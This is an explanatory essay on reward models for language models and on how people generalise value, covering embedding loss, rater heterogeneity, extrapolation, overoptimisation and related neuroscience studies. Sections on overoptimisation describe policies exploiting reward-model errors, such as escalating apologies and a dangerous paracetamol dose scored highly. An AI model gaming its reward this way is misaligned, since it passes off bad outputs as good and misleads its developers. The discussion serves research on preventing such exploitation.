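In each comparison, a randomly chosen rater agrees with the majority with probability 2/3. A model that predicted this probability every time would have an average penalty of 0.637 nats (units based on natural logarithms). A reward model does best by giving all three responses the same score, because raising one score increases the penalty in one comparison more than it reduces the penalty in the other. It then predicts 1/2 every time, for a penalty of 0.693 nats. The excess loss is the difference, 0.057 nats per comparison.

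Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split such losses into two parts. Let p be the true probability that a random rater prefers one response to another. Let q be the average of p over all the pairs that look the same to the head, and let σ(Δr) be the probability that the scores predict. Then

excess loss = average of D(p ‖ q) + average of D(q ‖ σ(Δr))

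Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra penalty for predicting the second probability when the first is correct. The first term is the embedding loss, caused by the distinctions the encoder discards. The second is the agreement cost, caused by the scores not fitting all the preferences at once. The next table applies the formula to the three responses, with losses in nats per comparison.

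| | Kept apart | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| True probability p of the majority's choice | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability q after encoding | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability predicted by the best scores | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Embedding loss | 0 | 0.057 |
| Agreement cost | 0.057 | 0 |
| Excess loss | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Merging the responses removes the whole agreement penalty, but the predictions are no better than before. Merging only a and c has the same effect, because the merged response beats b with probability 1/2, the average of 2/3 for a and 1/3 for c.

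### The bound and what it implies

The theory assumes that each rater has a hidden utility for every response and chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. The fixed orders above are a limiting case, in which the gaps in utility are so large that a rater never wavers. The loss uses the exact probabilities p, so errors from having too few ratings don't enter. To compare encoders, Dong and colleagues assume that each richer encoder keeps every distinction the poorer one made. They also require the scores to predict probabilities no further from 1/2 than q. Under this last condition,

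excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ C [ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ))]²

where e is the average squared difference between p and q. C is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle, after encoding, in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ. Each cycle counts with a weight of at most 1/4, which is smaller if one of its majorities is very lopsided.

A richer encoder can't increase e. Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on C that stays the same or rises as e falls. They conclude that both the poorest and the richest representations can be worse than one in between, and that the best size depends on the data.

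But the total doesn't necessarily rise when the lower limit on one part of it rises. In the three-rater example, with δ at 1/6, the bound is 0.012 if the encoder keeps the responses apart and 0.037 if it merges them, but the actual excess loss is 0.038 in both cases. This is below 0.057 because Dong and colleagues' average includes draws of the same response twice, which add no excess loss.

More generally, a head on the richer encoder can always copy the scores of a head on the poorer one by giving equal scores to the responses that the poorer encoder merged. So without the restriction on scores, the lowest achievable excess loss can't rise as the representation gets richer. The agreement cost can rise, but by no more than the embedding loss falls.

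Dong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated preferences and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If the encoders were nested and the scores were the best possible, the total couldn't have risen again, so how the scores were obtained may explain the increase. In the DPO tests, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its scores within each group of merged responses instead of refitting them. For the explicit reward models, gradient descent may have stopped before it reached the best scores. Separately, a developer with few ratings may still have good reason to prefer a smaller representation, because a larger one can overfit.

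Merging does little harm when the merged texts are close together and raters' utilities change slowly with distance. Suppose no rater's utility changes by more than L times the distance between two texts, and the encoder merges only texts within a distance ε of each other. Then e is at most L²ε²/4. If L is 2 and ε is 0.1, e is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 10 percentage points in p. But if distance is the number of edited characters, the paracetamol answers with 4 and 40 grams are almost as close as two texts can be, so L would have to be very large.

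Training the encoder and the head together doesn't guarantee a good balance. Dong and colleagues analyse repeated rounds in which high-scoring responses become more common and the reward model trains on the new mix. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall each round. The process can settle only when every remaining response to a prompt has the same score. Over ten rounds on simulated data, the total excess loss rose.

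### Learning what each rater wants

Separate heads could fit all three raters' orders if the encoder keeps a, b and c apart. But developers often pool comparisons without recording who made them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that pooled data can hide even the average preference. Suppose every rater in one population scores response A 0.345 points above B, while in another population 80% of raters score A 1 point higher and 20% score B 6 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters in both populations choose A 58.5% of the time, even though those in the second score B 0.4 points higher on average.

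Asking each rater the same question several times would distinguish these two populations, because a fifth of the raters in the second would almost always choose B. However, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that for any fixed number of repetitions, other pairs of populations give identical data but have opposite average preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly finds that anonymous choices show which response raters favour overall, but not why they disagree.

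Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied whether a transformer can infer a new rater's preferences from a few of that rater's choices, without retraining. All raters share one representation, but each has their own head weights θ. To estimate θ, the paper's simplified transformer multiplies the displacement between each pair of responses by +1 or −1, depending on which the rater chose, averages the results, and applies a fixed matrix.

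They prove that this can fail even with unlimited examples, because the average isn't proportional to θ. Suppose there is only one feature, and the two responses always differ by 1 in it. The average is then tanh(θ/2), which flattens out as θ grows:

| Rater's weight θ | Chance of choosing the response with more of the feature | Average of choices | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.762 | 0.190 |
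| 4 | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.062 |

Multiplying the average by 2.63 gives the right weight for the rater with θ = 2, but it gives 2.62 instead of 8 for the rater with θ = 8. Sun, Xu and Wei say that binary choices collapse different weights into representations that may be indistinguishable, but their proof shows only that no fixed linear rule can recover every rater's weight. The three averages in the table are different, so a rule that inverted the curve could recover each weight from unlimited choices. But with limited data, the raters are hard to tell apart. A rater with a weight of 8 would nearly always make 50 such choices in the same direction, and a rater with a weight of 4 has a 40% chance of doing the same.

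Response times help because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the model that Sun, Xu and Wei use, evidence for one response builds up at a rate equal to the score gap, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. The average times in the table follow from this model, in arbitrary units. The raters with weights of 4 and 8 make almost the same choices, but one takes about twice as long as the other. The score gap is exactly

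½ × (average choice ÷ average response time)

so a linear rule can now recover the weights.

*When Similar Representations Lead to Similar Learned Values* tested this on simulated raters and on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. The table shows how often each model predicted a choice correctly, for raters like those in training and for new kinds of rater.

| Test | Choices only: familiar raters | Choices only: new raters | With times: familiar raters | With times: new raters |
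|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simplified transformer | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2, 16 examples | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

The food choices are a more demanding test than the simulated data, because the simulated response times came from the same model of decision-making that the method assumes. On the food choices, using response times raised accuracy for new raters by about 7 points. The gain might be smaller for chatbot answers, because raters spend much of their time reading, and a long answer takes longer to read however strong the preference. Sun, Xu and Wei acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another option, collecting richer judgements such as comparisons among three responses instead of two.

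## Scores far from the rated examples

A reward model can learn the right distinctions from the ratings it is trained on and still give wrong scores to responses unlike any that raters have seen. Its scores for those responses depend largely on the kind of head it has.

Suppose a representation has a single coordinate, x, which measures how detailed an answer is. Raters gave 1 point to an answer at x = 1 and 2 points to an answer at x = 2. True quality rises until x = 3, then falls by one point per unit as answers become tedious. A linear head with a weight of 1 and a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel, in which a rating's influence fades with distance, both fit the two ratings exactly. For the Gaussian process, the table uses a length scale of 1, a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 2.

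| x | True quality | Linear head | Gaussian process: estimate | Gaussian process: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| 10 | −4 | 10 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The linear head's score rises by one point per unit of x without limit, and its output doesn't distinguish the guess at x = 10 from the rating at x = 2. The Gaussian process returns to its prior within about three length scales, and its standard deviation shows that the estimate there is a guess. The Gaussian process isn't always more accurate. At x = 3, the linear head happens to be right, while the Gaussian process is 1.71 points too low.

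The last layer of a language model usually rescales each representation to a roughly fixed length, so a linear head's scores can't grow without limit. But the head still gives its highest score to whichever representation lies furthest in the direction of its weights, even if nobody has rated anything similar.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Developers use a reward model to train a language model, called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses more often. If the policy can write answers anywhere between x = 0 and x = 10, training on the linear head's scores moves it to x = 10, where the true quality is −4. The Gaussian process's estimate peaks near x = 2.1, so a policy trained on it stays close to the rated answers. It avoids the bad answer at x = 10 but also misses the best one.

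Selecting high-scoring responses favours those whose scores are too high, even when all the responses resemble the rated examples. Suppose each response's score is its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 responses then scores 3.55 on average, half from quality and half from error. Selection still improves quality in this case. But if errors are larger for responses unlike the rated examples, stronger selection can increasingly pick responses for their errors, and quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

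In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxy reward models on the choices of a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human raters, and then optimised responses against the proxies. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, then stalled or fell. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, not how far its responses have moved in a representation space. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, the pattern also appears with DPO and when developers pick the best of several answers.

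In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the amount of rating data affects the peak. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used the proxies to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the largest gold gain at any number of answers.

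The peak gain grew very slowly with M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. A line in ln M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, but tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(ln M). The fits were slightly worse when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

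They derived the formula from a simple model, in which the gain over the original policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Picking the best of N answers corresponds to K = ln N − (N − 1)/N. For the best of 64, K is 3.2 and the limit is 2.5 standard deviations. For the best of 8,192, K is 8.0 and the limit is 4.0. Once K exceeds the second term, only more comparisons can raise the limit.

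But the model assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the quality of every other, so a rating gives no information about an unrated response, however near. Taken literally, the model predicts no gain on answers that never appeared in a comparison, and the experiment used only such answers. The good fit is therefore a useful regularity, but it doesn't show that the model explains how reward models generalise.

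Their proof also clarifies where overoptimisation comes from. It uses a proxy that scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so the chosen response's expected quality equals its expected score, however hard the policy optimises. A Gaussian process scores responses this way if its prior and noise assumptions are right, but a linear head that keeps extrapolating past the peak in quality does not.

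### Uncertainty from the last layer

Developers can try to keep a policy near the rated examples by subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) calculates this uncertainty using only the reward model's last-layer representations. The less a response resembles the training data, the more uncertain its score is taken to be.

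*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several such methods, gives a formula for a Bayesian linear head. This head has a Gaussian distribution over its weights instead of a single best guess:

uncertainty = √(hᵀ A⁻¹ h), where A = Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the rated pairs, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose λ is 1 and there are 99 rated pairs, and the two responses in each pair differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. A response at (10, 0) then has an uncertainty of 1, while one at (0, 10) has an uncertainty of 10. Both are equally far from the origin, but the raters only compared responses that differed in the first coordinate.

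Along a direction with many ratings, this penalty may not stop the policy from moving further from the rated examples. If the head's weight on the first coordinate is 1 and developers subtract twice the uncertainty, a response at (x, 0) with positive x has a penalised score of x − 2(0.1x) = 0.8x. The penalised score rises without limit because the score and the uncertainty both grow in proportion to x.

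*RewardUQ* also compared ensembles, which train several heads or several versions of the encoder and measure how much their scores differ. No method performed best throughout. Methods with a fixed encoder did much better when the encoder came from a model already trained to predict preferences, so the choice of representation space mattered a good deal. The experiments tested accuracy and calibration but didn't include training a policy, so they don't show which method best prevents overoptimisation.

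### Outliers in a compressed space

*InfoRM* (2024) measures distance in a space designed to hold only information about preference. Its encoder maps each response to a Gaussian distribution instead of a point. The encoder is trained to produce distributions that help predict the rater's choice, with a penalty for differing from a standard Gaussian centred on zero. Information that doesn't help the prediction still adds to the penalty, so training tends to remove it.

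Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the method with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the response's compressed representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of responses from the language model before reinforcement learning. If those responses have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a displacement of 2 counts as 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. D therefore measures distance from the earlier model's responses, which may differ from the responses people rated.

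Across four language models and fifteen data sets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting the reward model were consistently much further away than normal ones. The researchers then subtracted a multiple of D from the score during training. The table compares policies trained with and without this penalty, both using InfoRM scores. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the penalised policy won and lost, as judged by GPT-4, and the rest were ties.

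| Test prompts | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2, 24.2 | 31.5, 19.4 | 31.5, 28.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | 28.6, 27.6 | 30.7, 23.5 | 34.2, 21.0 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2, 16.3 | 42.0, 20.3 | 34.8, 19.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3, 18.1 | 45.4, 24.1 | 36.4, 18.2 |

The penalty helped most on the two sets of safety prompts. On general prompts, the gains were sometimes too small to matter.

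Using outliers as a warning of overoptimisation depends on the compressed space. *InfoRM* reports that outliers in an ordinary reward model were not necessarily overoptimised responses, and that its detection method may not apply to such models. Miao and colleagues also saw the link between outliers and overoptimisation only in the compressed space.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) changes the encoder's training instead of using distance from the rated examples as a sign that a score may be unreliable. The encoder is still trained on text generation while the head learns preferences, which helps the encoder retain information that wasn't needed to fit the rated pairs.

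### Updating the reward model with the policy

As the policy changes, a fixed reward model has to score responses that are less like those it was trained on. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, therefore update the reward model during training, using the policy's hidden states (its internal vectors for each token). In one run they describe, the reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy apologised more and more until training collapsed.

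To check whether hidden states contain information about preference, the researchers ran 100 chosen and 100 rejected responses from UltraFeedback through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and averaged each response's hidden states. Across all 19,900 pairs, responses with the same label had a higher average cosine similarity than responses with different labels, and the difference grew in deeper layers. For 300 of the pairs, the researchers also compared similarity at layer 30 with the gap between the two responses' scores from a Skywork reward model. More similar responses had smaller score gaps, and the researchers describe this correlation as strong.

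So closeness in one model's embedding space partly predicts another model's scores. But both models are from the Llama family. Most pairs also combined responses to different prompts, so two responses labelled "chosen" may not be equally good.

A second test is more relevant to overoptimisation. The researchers sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model. The average similarity was 0.75 among normal responses, 0.67 among exploiting ones and 0.45 between the two groups.

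The R2M method stores the policy's last-layer hidden states as the policy writes each response. An attention layer combines them into one vector, giving more weight to those that best match the reward model's last-token representation. The reward model's head then scores a weighted average of this vector and the original representation. The original representation has all the weight at first. For Llama-3-8B, its weight falls to 60% over the first 44% of training and stays there.

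After each policy update, R2M also trains the attention layer and the head, with the encoder frozen. For each prompt, it treats the policy's highest-scoring response as chosen and its lowest-scoring response as rejected. The policy's responses become more alike as training proceeds, so a second term in the loss pushes apart the scores of responses to the same prompt. Nobody provides new ratings, so if the reward model overrates apologies, an apologetic response can become the chosen one, and training on it can reinforce the mistake.

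The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The chat columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives win rates against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, chat | Qwen2.5-3B, chat | Pythia-2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
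| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Reward model trained further beforehand | 30.5% | 22.8% | 67.3% |
| Head updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 15.8% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on all three tasks. Using the hidden states without updates gave worse results than using a fixed reward model, and replacing them with random noise was similarly harmful. R2M's chat answers were about 8% shorter than those produced with the fixed reward model, so extra length doesn't explain the gains.

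The reward model's accuracy on 1,024 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy and to 77.4% with the Qwen policy. This is the best evidence for R2M, because the labels on those pairs didn't come from the reward model's own scores. The labels it makes from its own scores for training may usually be right, because the best and worst of several responses are often easy to tell apart. Those labels also account for only part of the gain. On Llama chat, a version trained only to push scores apart achieved about half of the improvement from 28.4% to 34.5%, reaching 31.5%.

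Huang and colleagues conclude that R2M lets the policy move further from its starting point without overoptimisation. The final win rates support this, but higher scores during training don't, because R2M changes the scoring. The researchers also didn't track an independent measure of quality as the KL divergence grew, so their experiments don't show where quality would peak.

A theorem in the paper puts an upper bound on R2M's scoring error, and the bound falls as the cosine similarity between R2M's hidden states and ideal ones rises. The proof uses cosine similarity to bound the distance between two vectors. This works only if the vectors have the same length, because vectors of different lengths can point the same way and still be far apart. Even with a corrected proof, a smaller upper bound wouldn't guarantee a smaller error.

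### Errors that distance can't detect

Distance from the rated examples is little help in detecting wrong scores for answers close to them. Suppose a rater gives 2 points to the answer with 4 grams of paracetamol. The answer with 40 grams is 0.1 away, so a Gaussian process with the same settings as before estimates its score as 1.99, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. A penalty on uncertainty would hardly lower the score of this dangerous answer.

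Uncertainty can be low even when the ratings are wrong. In the formula for the Bayesian linear head, swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves A unchanged, so the uncertainty would be the same if the raters had made every choice the other way round. If raters keep missing subtle lies, more of their ratings will lower the uncertainty of scores that are still wrong.

A distance penalty can also reject good responses just because they are unusual. In the example with detailed answers, the best answer is at x = 3. Subtracting one standard deviation from the Gaussian process's estimate there gives −0.19, which is lower than the score of the mediocre answer at x = 1.

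Miao and colleagues found that normal responses from trained policies mostly stayed near those of the original model, which suggests that this drawback may be modest in their compressed space. But GPT-4 identified exploitation by looking for common patterns, so it could have labelled a new kind of exploit as normal if it stayed close to the original responses.

Developers can also send uncertain responses to raters instead of penalising them. A rating at x = 3 would show that the answer deserves 3 points. But this rule probably wouldn't select the 40-gram answer, because the model's uncertainty about it is low.

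## How people spread value across similar things

The raters whose choices train a reward model also have to judge things they have never met before, and they too rely on similarity. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how far a response to one thing extends to another. The probability of treating the two alike falls roughly exponentially with the distance d between them:

g(d) = exp(−kd)

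where k sets how quickly the response fades. If k is 1, the probability is 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at a distance of 2 and 5% at a distance of 3.

The distance is psychological rather than physical, and Shepard inferred it from people's mistakes, as Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024) explain in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*. The method places two things close together if people often confuse them. The law can still fail, even though the distances come from the mistakes it is meant to explain. Ten stimuli form 45 pairs, but their positions on a flat map take only 20 numbers, so the map may not fit all the pairs.

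In Shepard's space, one unit of distance has the same effect in every direction, but a linear reward head's score changes only with the part of a displacement that lies along its weights. Shepard's exponential curve also differs from the radial basis function kernel, although Wu, Meder and Schulz point out that the two produce similar patterns. At a distance of 0.1, the exponential has fallen to 0.90, while the kernel with a length scale of 1 is at 0.995.

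Shepard derived the law from uncertainty about where a category ends. Suppose a bird eats a berry and falls ill. Other berries within some range of colours will also make it ill, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range is or where it starts. If the range has width s, a berry at distance d from the first in colour falls inside it with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. The bird averages this probability over all the widths it considers possible. If it gives width s a probability density of k²s exp(−ks), the average is exactly exp(−kd), and many other distributions give a similar result.

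More examples should narrow the generalisation. If the examples come at random from a range of width s, the likelihood of n examples is proportional to 1/sⁿ. Doubling the width halves the likelihood of one example but cuts the likelihood of three to an eighth. A kernel with a fixed length scale doesn't narrow in this way.

Philosophers and psychologists have long objected that similarity is too flexible to explain much, since any two things are alike in countless ways. An experiment on value therefore has to specify what makes its items similar.

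### Similar positions and similar looks

Charley Wu and colleagues used position in a study of how people search for rewards, published in 2018. Participants saw a row of 30 tiles or a grid of 121, and each tile hid a reward. Tiles close together had similar rewards, but people could make only a limited number of clicks, either 20 or 40 on the grid. The model that best predicted their choices learned the rewards with a Gaussian process, then added a bonus for uncertainty:

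estimated reward + β × standard deviation

If β is 0.5, a tile with an estimate of 60 and a standard deviation of 5 gets 62.5, while a less familiar one with an estimate of 50 and a standard deviation of 30 gets 65, so the model favours the unfamiliar tile. Developers who want to prevent overoptimisation instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty. The difference makes sense because a player who picks a disappointing tile loses one click and learns something, while training a policy on a fixed reward model gives no sign that a score was wrong.

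People also generalised less far than they should have, given how smoothly the rewards varied. But the researchers had built that smoothness into the grid, so the study shows that people can exploit smooth rewards but doesn't show that they would notice an abrupt change in reward.

In 2004, Fazio, Eiser and Shook studied similarity of appearance with a game in which players had to survive on a planet where the only food was beans. The beans varied in shape, from round to oblong, and in number of speckles, with ten levels of each. Players saw 36 of the 100 possible beans and decided whether to eat each one. Eating a good bean gave them energy, and eating a bad one took it away.

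When players later judged beans they had never seen, they tended to dislike those that resembled bad beans and like those that resembled good ones. Dislike spread further than liking, so a law with a single k can't describe both. Players also learned the bad beans better than the good ones. Someone who wrongly avoids a good bean gets no feedback, and so can go on avoiding it and others that look like it.

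Brain scans show a similar gradient. *How glitter relates to gold* (2012) found it in the striatum, a region involved in learning about rewards, and a model that spreads reward predictions by similarity accounted for it. People whose striatum was more strongly connected with the hippocampus, which is important for memory, generalised less widely.

### Value that travels by association

Two things can also be similar because their payoffs change together, whatever they look like. In *Generalization of value in reinforcement learning by humans*, Wimmer, Daw and Shohamy (2012) had people choose repeatedly among four options. The options formed pairs whose chances of reward rose and fell together, but nobody told the participants this.

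A basic reinforcement learning model updates only the chosen option, moving its estimated value V towards the reward r by α(r − V). With α at 0.3, a reward of 1 raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.65. The researchers compared this with a model that also passes feedback to the paired option. If the paired option starts at 0.5 and moves half as far, it rises to 0.575. The second model better explained people's choices and the activity in their striatum. This spillover was useful here because a reward from one option was evidence about the other.

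Wimmer and Shohamy (2012) found in *Preference by Association* that value can also spread without such evidence. According to Live Science's *Brain's Unconscious Bias Sways Decisions*, 28 people did three tasks in a scanner. First they saw photographs of faces, body parts or landscapes, each always paired with the same colourfully patterned circle. They then saw only the circles, half of which earned them a dollar. Finally they chose between two photographs, or between two circles, for the chance of another prize.

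Most people preferred the photographs that had been paired with money-earning circles, although no photograph had ever come with a reward. The strength of this preference varied a good deal from person to person. Participants reported no memory of the pairings. Participants were also unaware of the pairings in *Temporal structure in associative retrieval*, a later study that used a slightly modified version of the task.

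A photograph of a face doesn't look like a coloured circle, so the preference can't come from similar appearance. It could arise in at least two ways. Seeing the rewarded circle might remind people of the photograph, so that the photograph gains value at that moment. Or seeing the photograph later might remind them of the circle and its value. The scans support the first explanation, because people whose hippocampus was more active during the reward task showed a stronger preference afterwards.

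A stronger connection between hippocampus and striatum also predicted the preference, so it went with more spread of value between associated items. In *How glitter relates to gold*, a stronger connection went with less spread between items that looked alike. Both results are possible if the hippocampus helps people remember specific items, because a precise memory keeps lookalikes apart while linking a particular photograph to a particular circle. We therefore can't describe someone as generalising widely or narrowly without saying what kind of nearness we mean.

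### Shared structure and opposite effects

People can also transfer values between situations that share only a hidden structure. In *Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization* (Vaidya, Jones and colleagues, 2021), participants decided whether to sell pictures of various items. Whether a sale paid depended on the type of item and the background scene. The nine scenes formed three hidden groups, and each type of item had the same chance of paying in every scene within a group.

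Participants first learned how hands, foods and leaves sold in all nine scenes, which revealed how the scenes were grouped. They then learned about faces, animals and objects in just one scene from each group. In the final test, they sold these new items in the other six scenes without feedback. The participants whose brains were scanned were right 96% of the time on the first trial.

That figure overstates how well people in general do this, because the researchers scanned only those who had already passed a test of the same skill. In the first session, 48% of participants passed, and 75% had passed by the third. The first decision took about 4 seconds, compared with just over 1 second for later ones, so people seem to have worked out the answer deliberately. Vaidya and colleagues compared four models of these response times, two that retrieved memories through chains of association and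 two that grouped scenes under hidden states. One of the hidden-state models fitted best, so association alone doesn't seem to explain this kind of transfer.

People sometimes treat a reward for one thing as evidence against another. Colas, Dundon and colleagues, in *Reinforcement learning with associative or discriminative generalization across states and actions*, used a task whose structure encouraged this inverse generalisation. Suppose the left button is rewarded when a blue picture is on the screen and the right button is rewarded when an orange one is, and the two sometimes swap. If left stops being rewarded for blue, it should now be rewarded for orange. A model that applied feedback to other states and actions, in the same or the opposite direction, described people's choices most precisely. Some participants made the right inference, some made a false one and some made none. Good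 learners differed from the others mainly in how they generalised across states, and to a lesser extent in how they generalised across actions.

The dot product can produce inverse generalisation because it is negative when two representations point in roughly opposite directions. Shepard's exponential and radial basis function kernels cannot, because they are never negative. Suppose a training step adds a multiple of a response's representation to the weights of a linear head. If the response is at (1, 2) and the step raises its score by 1 point, the score of a response at (−1, −2) falls by 1 point.

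### Whether approval passes between ideas

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, proposed in 2023 that approval spreads between ideas in much the same way. His argument has four premises:

1. The brain learns to predict what it will see and hear, especially language. This learning arranges concepts in a latent space, so their positions depend on a person's culture and experience.
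2. The brain also learns a reward model on that space, which estimates how good each concept is.
3. The reward model generalises smoothly. If someone thinks well of one concept, they will tend to think well of its neighbours, even when the two are logically independent.
4. Hearing two concepts together again and again moves them closer in the latent space.

Repeatedly pairing two concepts should therefore spread approval from one to the other. Suppose a woman supports high-speed rail and keeps hearing it mentioned alongside rent control. Her representations of the two policies become more similar, and she warms to rent control without considering whether it works. Millidge uses this to explain why logically unrelated political opinions tend to occur together, and why propaganda can work through repetition alone.

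He presents all this as speculation that runs well ahead of the science and is almost certainly wrong in many respects, although he believes the core of it. The experiment with photographs and circles gives the conclusion some support, since value passed between items whose only link was that people had seen them together. But it doesn't show that the items moved closer in a latent space, and a preference between two unfamiliar photographs is a much smaller thing than a political conviction.

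The argument depends on direction as well as distance. Suppose the reward model is a linear head with weights (0, 1). Rail, at (0, 4), scores 4, and rent control, at (3, 0), scores 0.

| Effect of repeated pairing | Distance between the two | Rail's score | Rent control's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Rent control moves to (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Rent control moves to (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
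| Both move, to (0.75, 3) and (2.25, 1) | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |

Rent control gains no approval if it moves only along the first coordinate, which might reflect that both policies are often in the news. If both concepts move, rail loses as much approval as rent control gains. Moving concepts closer together can therefore make the liked one less popular, as well as passing approval to its new neighbour, as Millidge describes.

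Opposites are another difficulty, since language encoders often place them close together. If approval simply spread to neighbours, someone who believed in a right to abortion would also tend to favour banning abortion. People's reward models, if they have them, must be able to assign very different values to two opposites that are close together.

The bundles of opinions also don't show whether the explanation is right. People might adopt their group's opinions to fit in, or because they trust its leaders, and either would produce the same bundles. Millidge accepts that social pressure strengthens the effect, and suggests that agreeing with one's coalition may often be a better policy than working everything out from scratch. A better test would be to pair unfamiliar proposals at random, without saying who supports them, and check whether approval of one still spreads to the other.

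He argues that this weakness is inevitable in any mind that keeps learning by prediction, seldom gets direct rewards and corrects its reward model slowly. Reward models for chatbots often don't meet the first condition. If developers freeze the encoder, repetition can't move one concept closer to another, although retraining the head can still change both scores.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, whose work partly inspired the argument, replied that he had imagined a slightly different mechanism, in which a very active concept in the brain makes related concepts slightly active too, and those affect the overall judgement. Thinking about rent control would bring rail to mind a little, and some of the approval of rent control would come from rail. Byrnes guessed that this was probably mathematically the same as nearness in a latent space.

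He is right in a simple linear case. Suppose thinking about rent control activates the concept of rent control at strength 1 and the concept of rail at strength 0.25. If rail is worth 4 and rent control is worth nothing by itself, the total value is 0.25 × 4 = 1. We can also represent rent control as a vector of the two strengths, (1, 0.25). A reward head with weights (0, 4) gives that vector the same score of 1.

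The activation account makes it easier to see that the effect can run in only one direction. Rent control might bring rail to mind, but not the reverse. Rail's vector is then (0, 1), which still scores 4. Distance is the same in both directions, so distance alone wouldn't tell us which concept gains.

Byrnes also doubted Millidge's emphasis on language, because people can easily value one meaning of a word and not another, and some people struggle to put their values into words at all. Millidge answered that by "linguistic" he meant abstract, high-level representations in the brain, which mostly correspond to words but aren't the words themselves, so double meanings aren't a serious problem for his view. A modern language model also represents a word differently in different sentences, so a reward model can score "a fair judge" and "a fair at the seaside" quite differently.

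### A cue that changed value overnight

An experiment on rats is harder to explain if approval is stored at places in a latent space. Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats with two levers. One lever appeared just before the rats received a sugar solution in the mouth, and the other just before they received a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats approached the sugar lever and avoided the salt lever.

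The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium, a state they had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it. They hadn't yet tasted the salt in this state, so they couldn't have learned that it was now pleasant.

A reward model that scores only the lever can't do this. If every past encounter supports a score of −3, the score remains −3 until new experience changes it. Adding the body's sodium level as another input to a linear head isn't enough, because a shortage would then shift both levers' scores by the same amount. The weight on salt has to depend on the sodium level. The rats had never experienced a shortage, so they couldn't have learned that by smooth generalisation from their past. A Gaussian process would have returned to its prior, leaving them indifferent.

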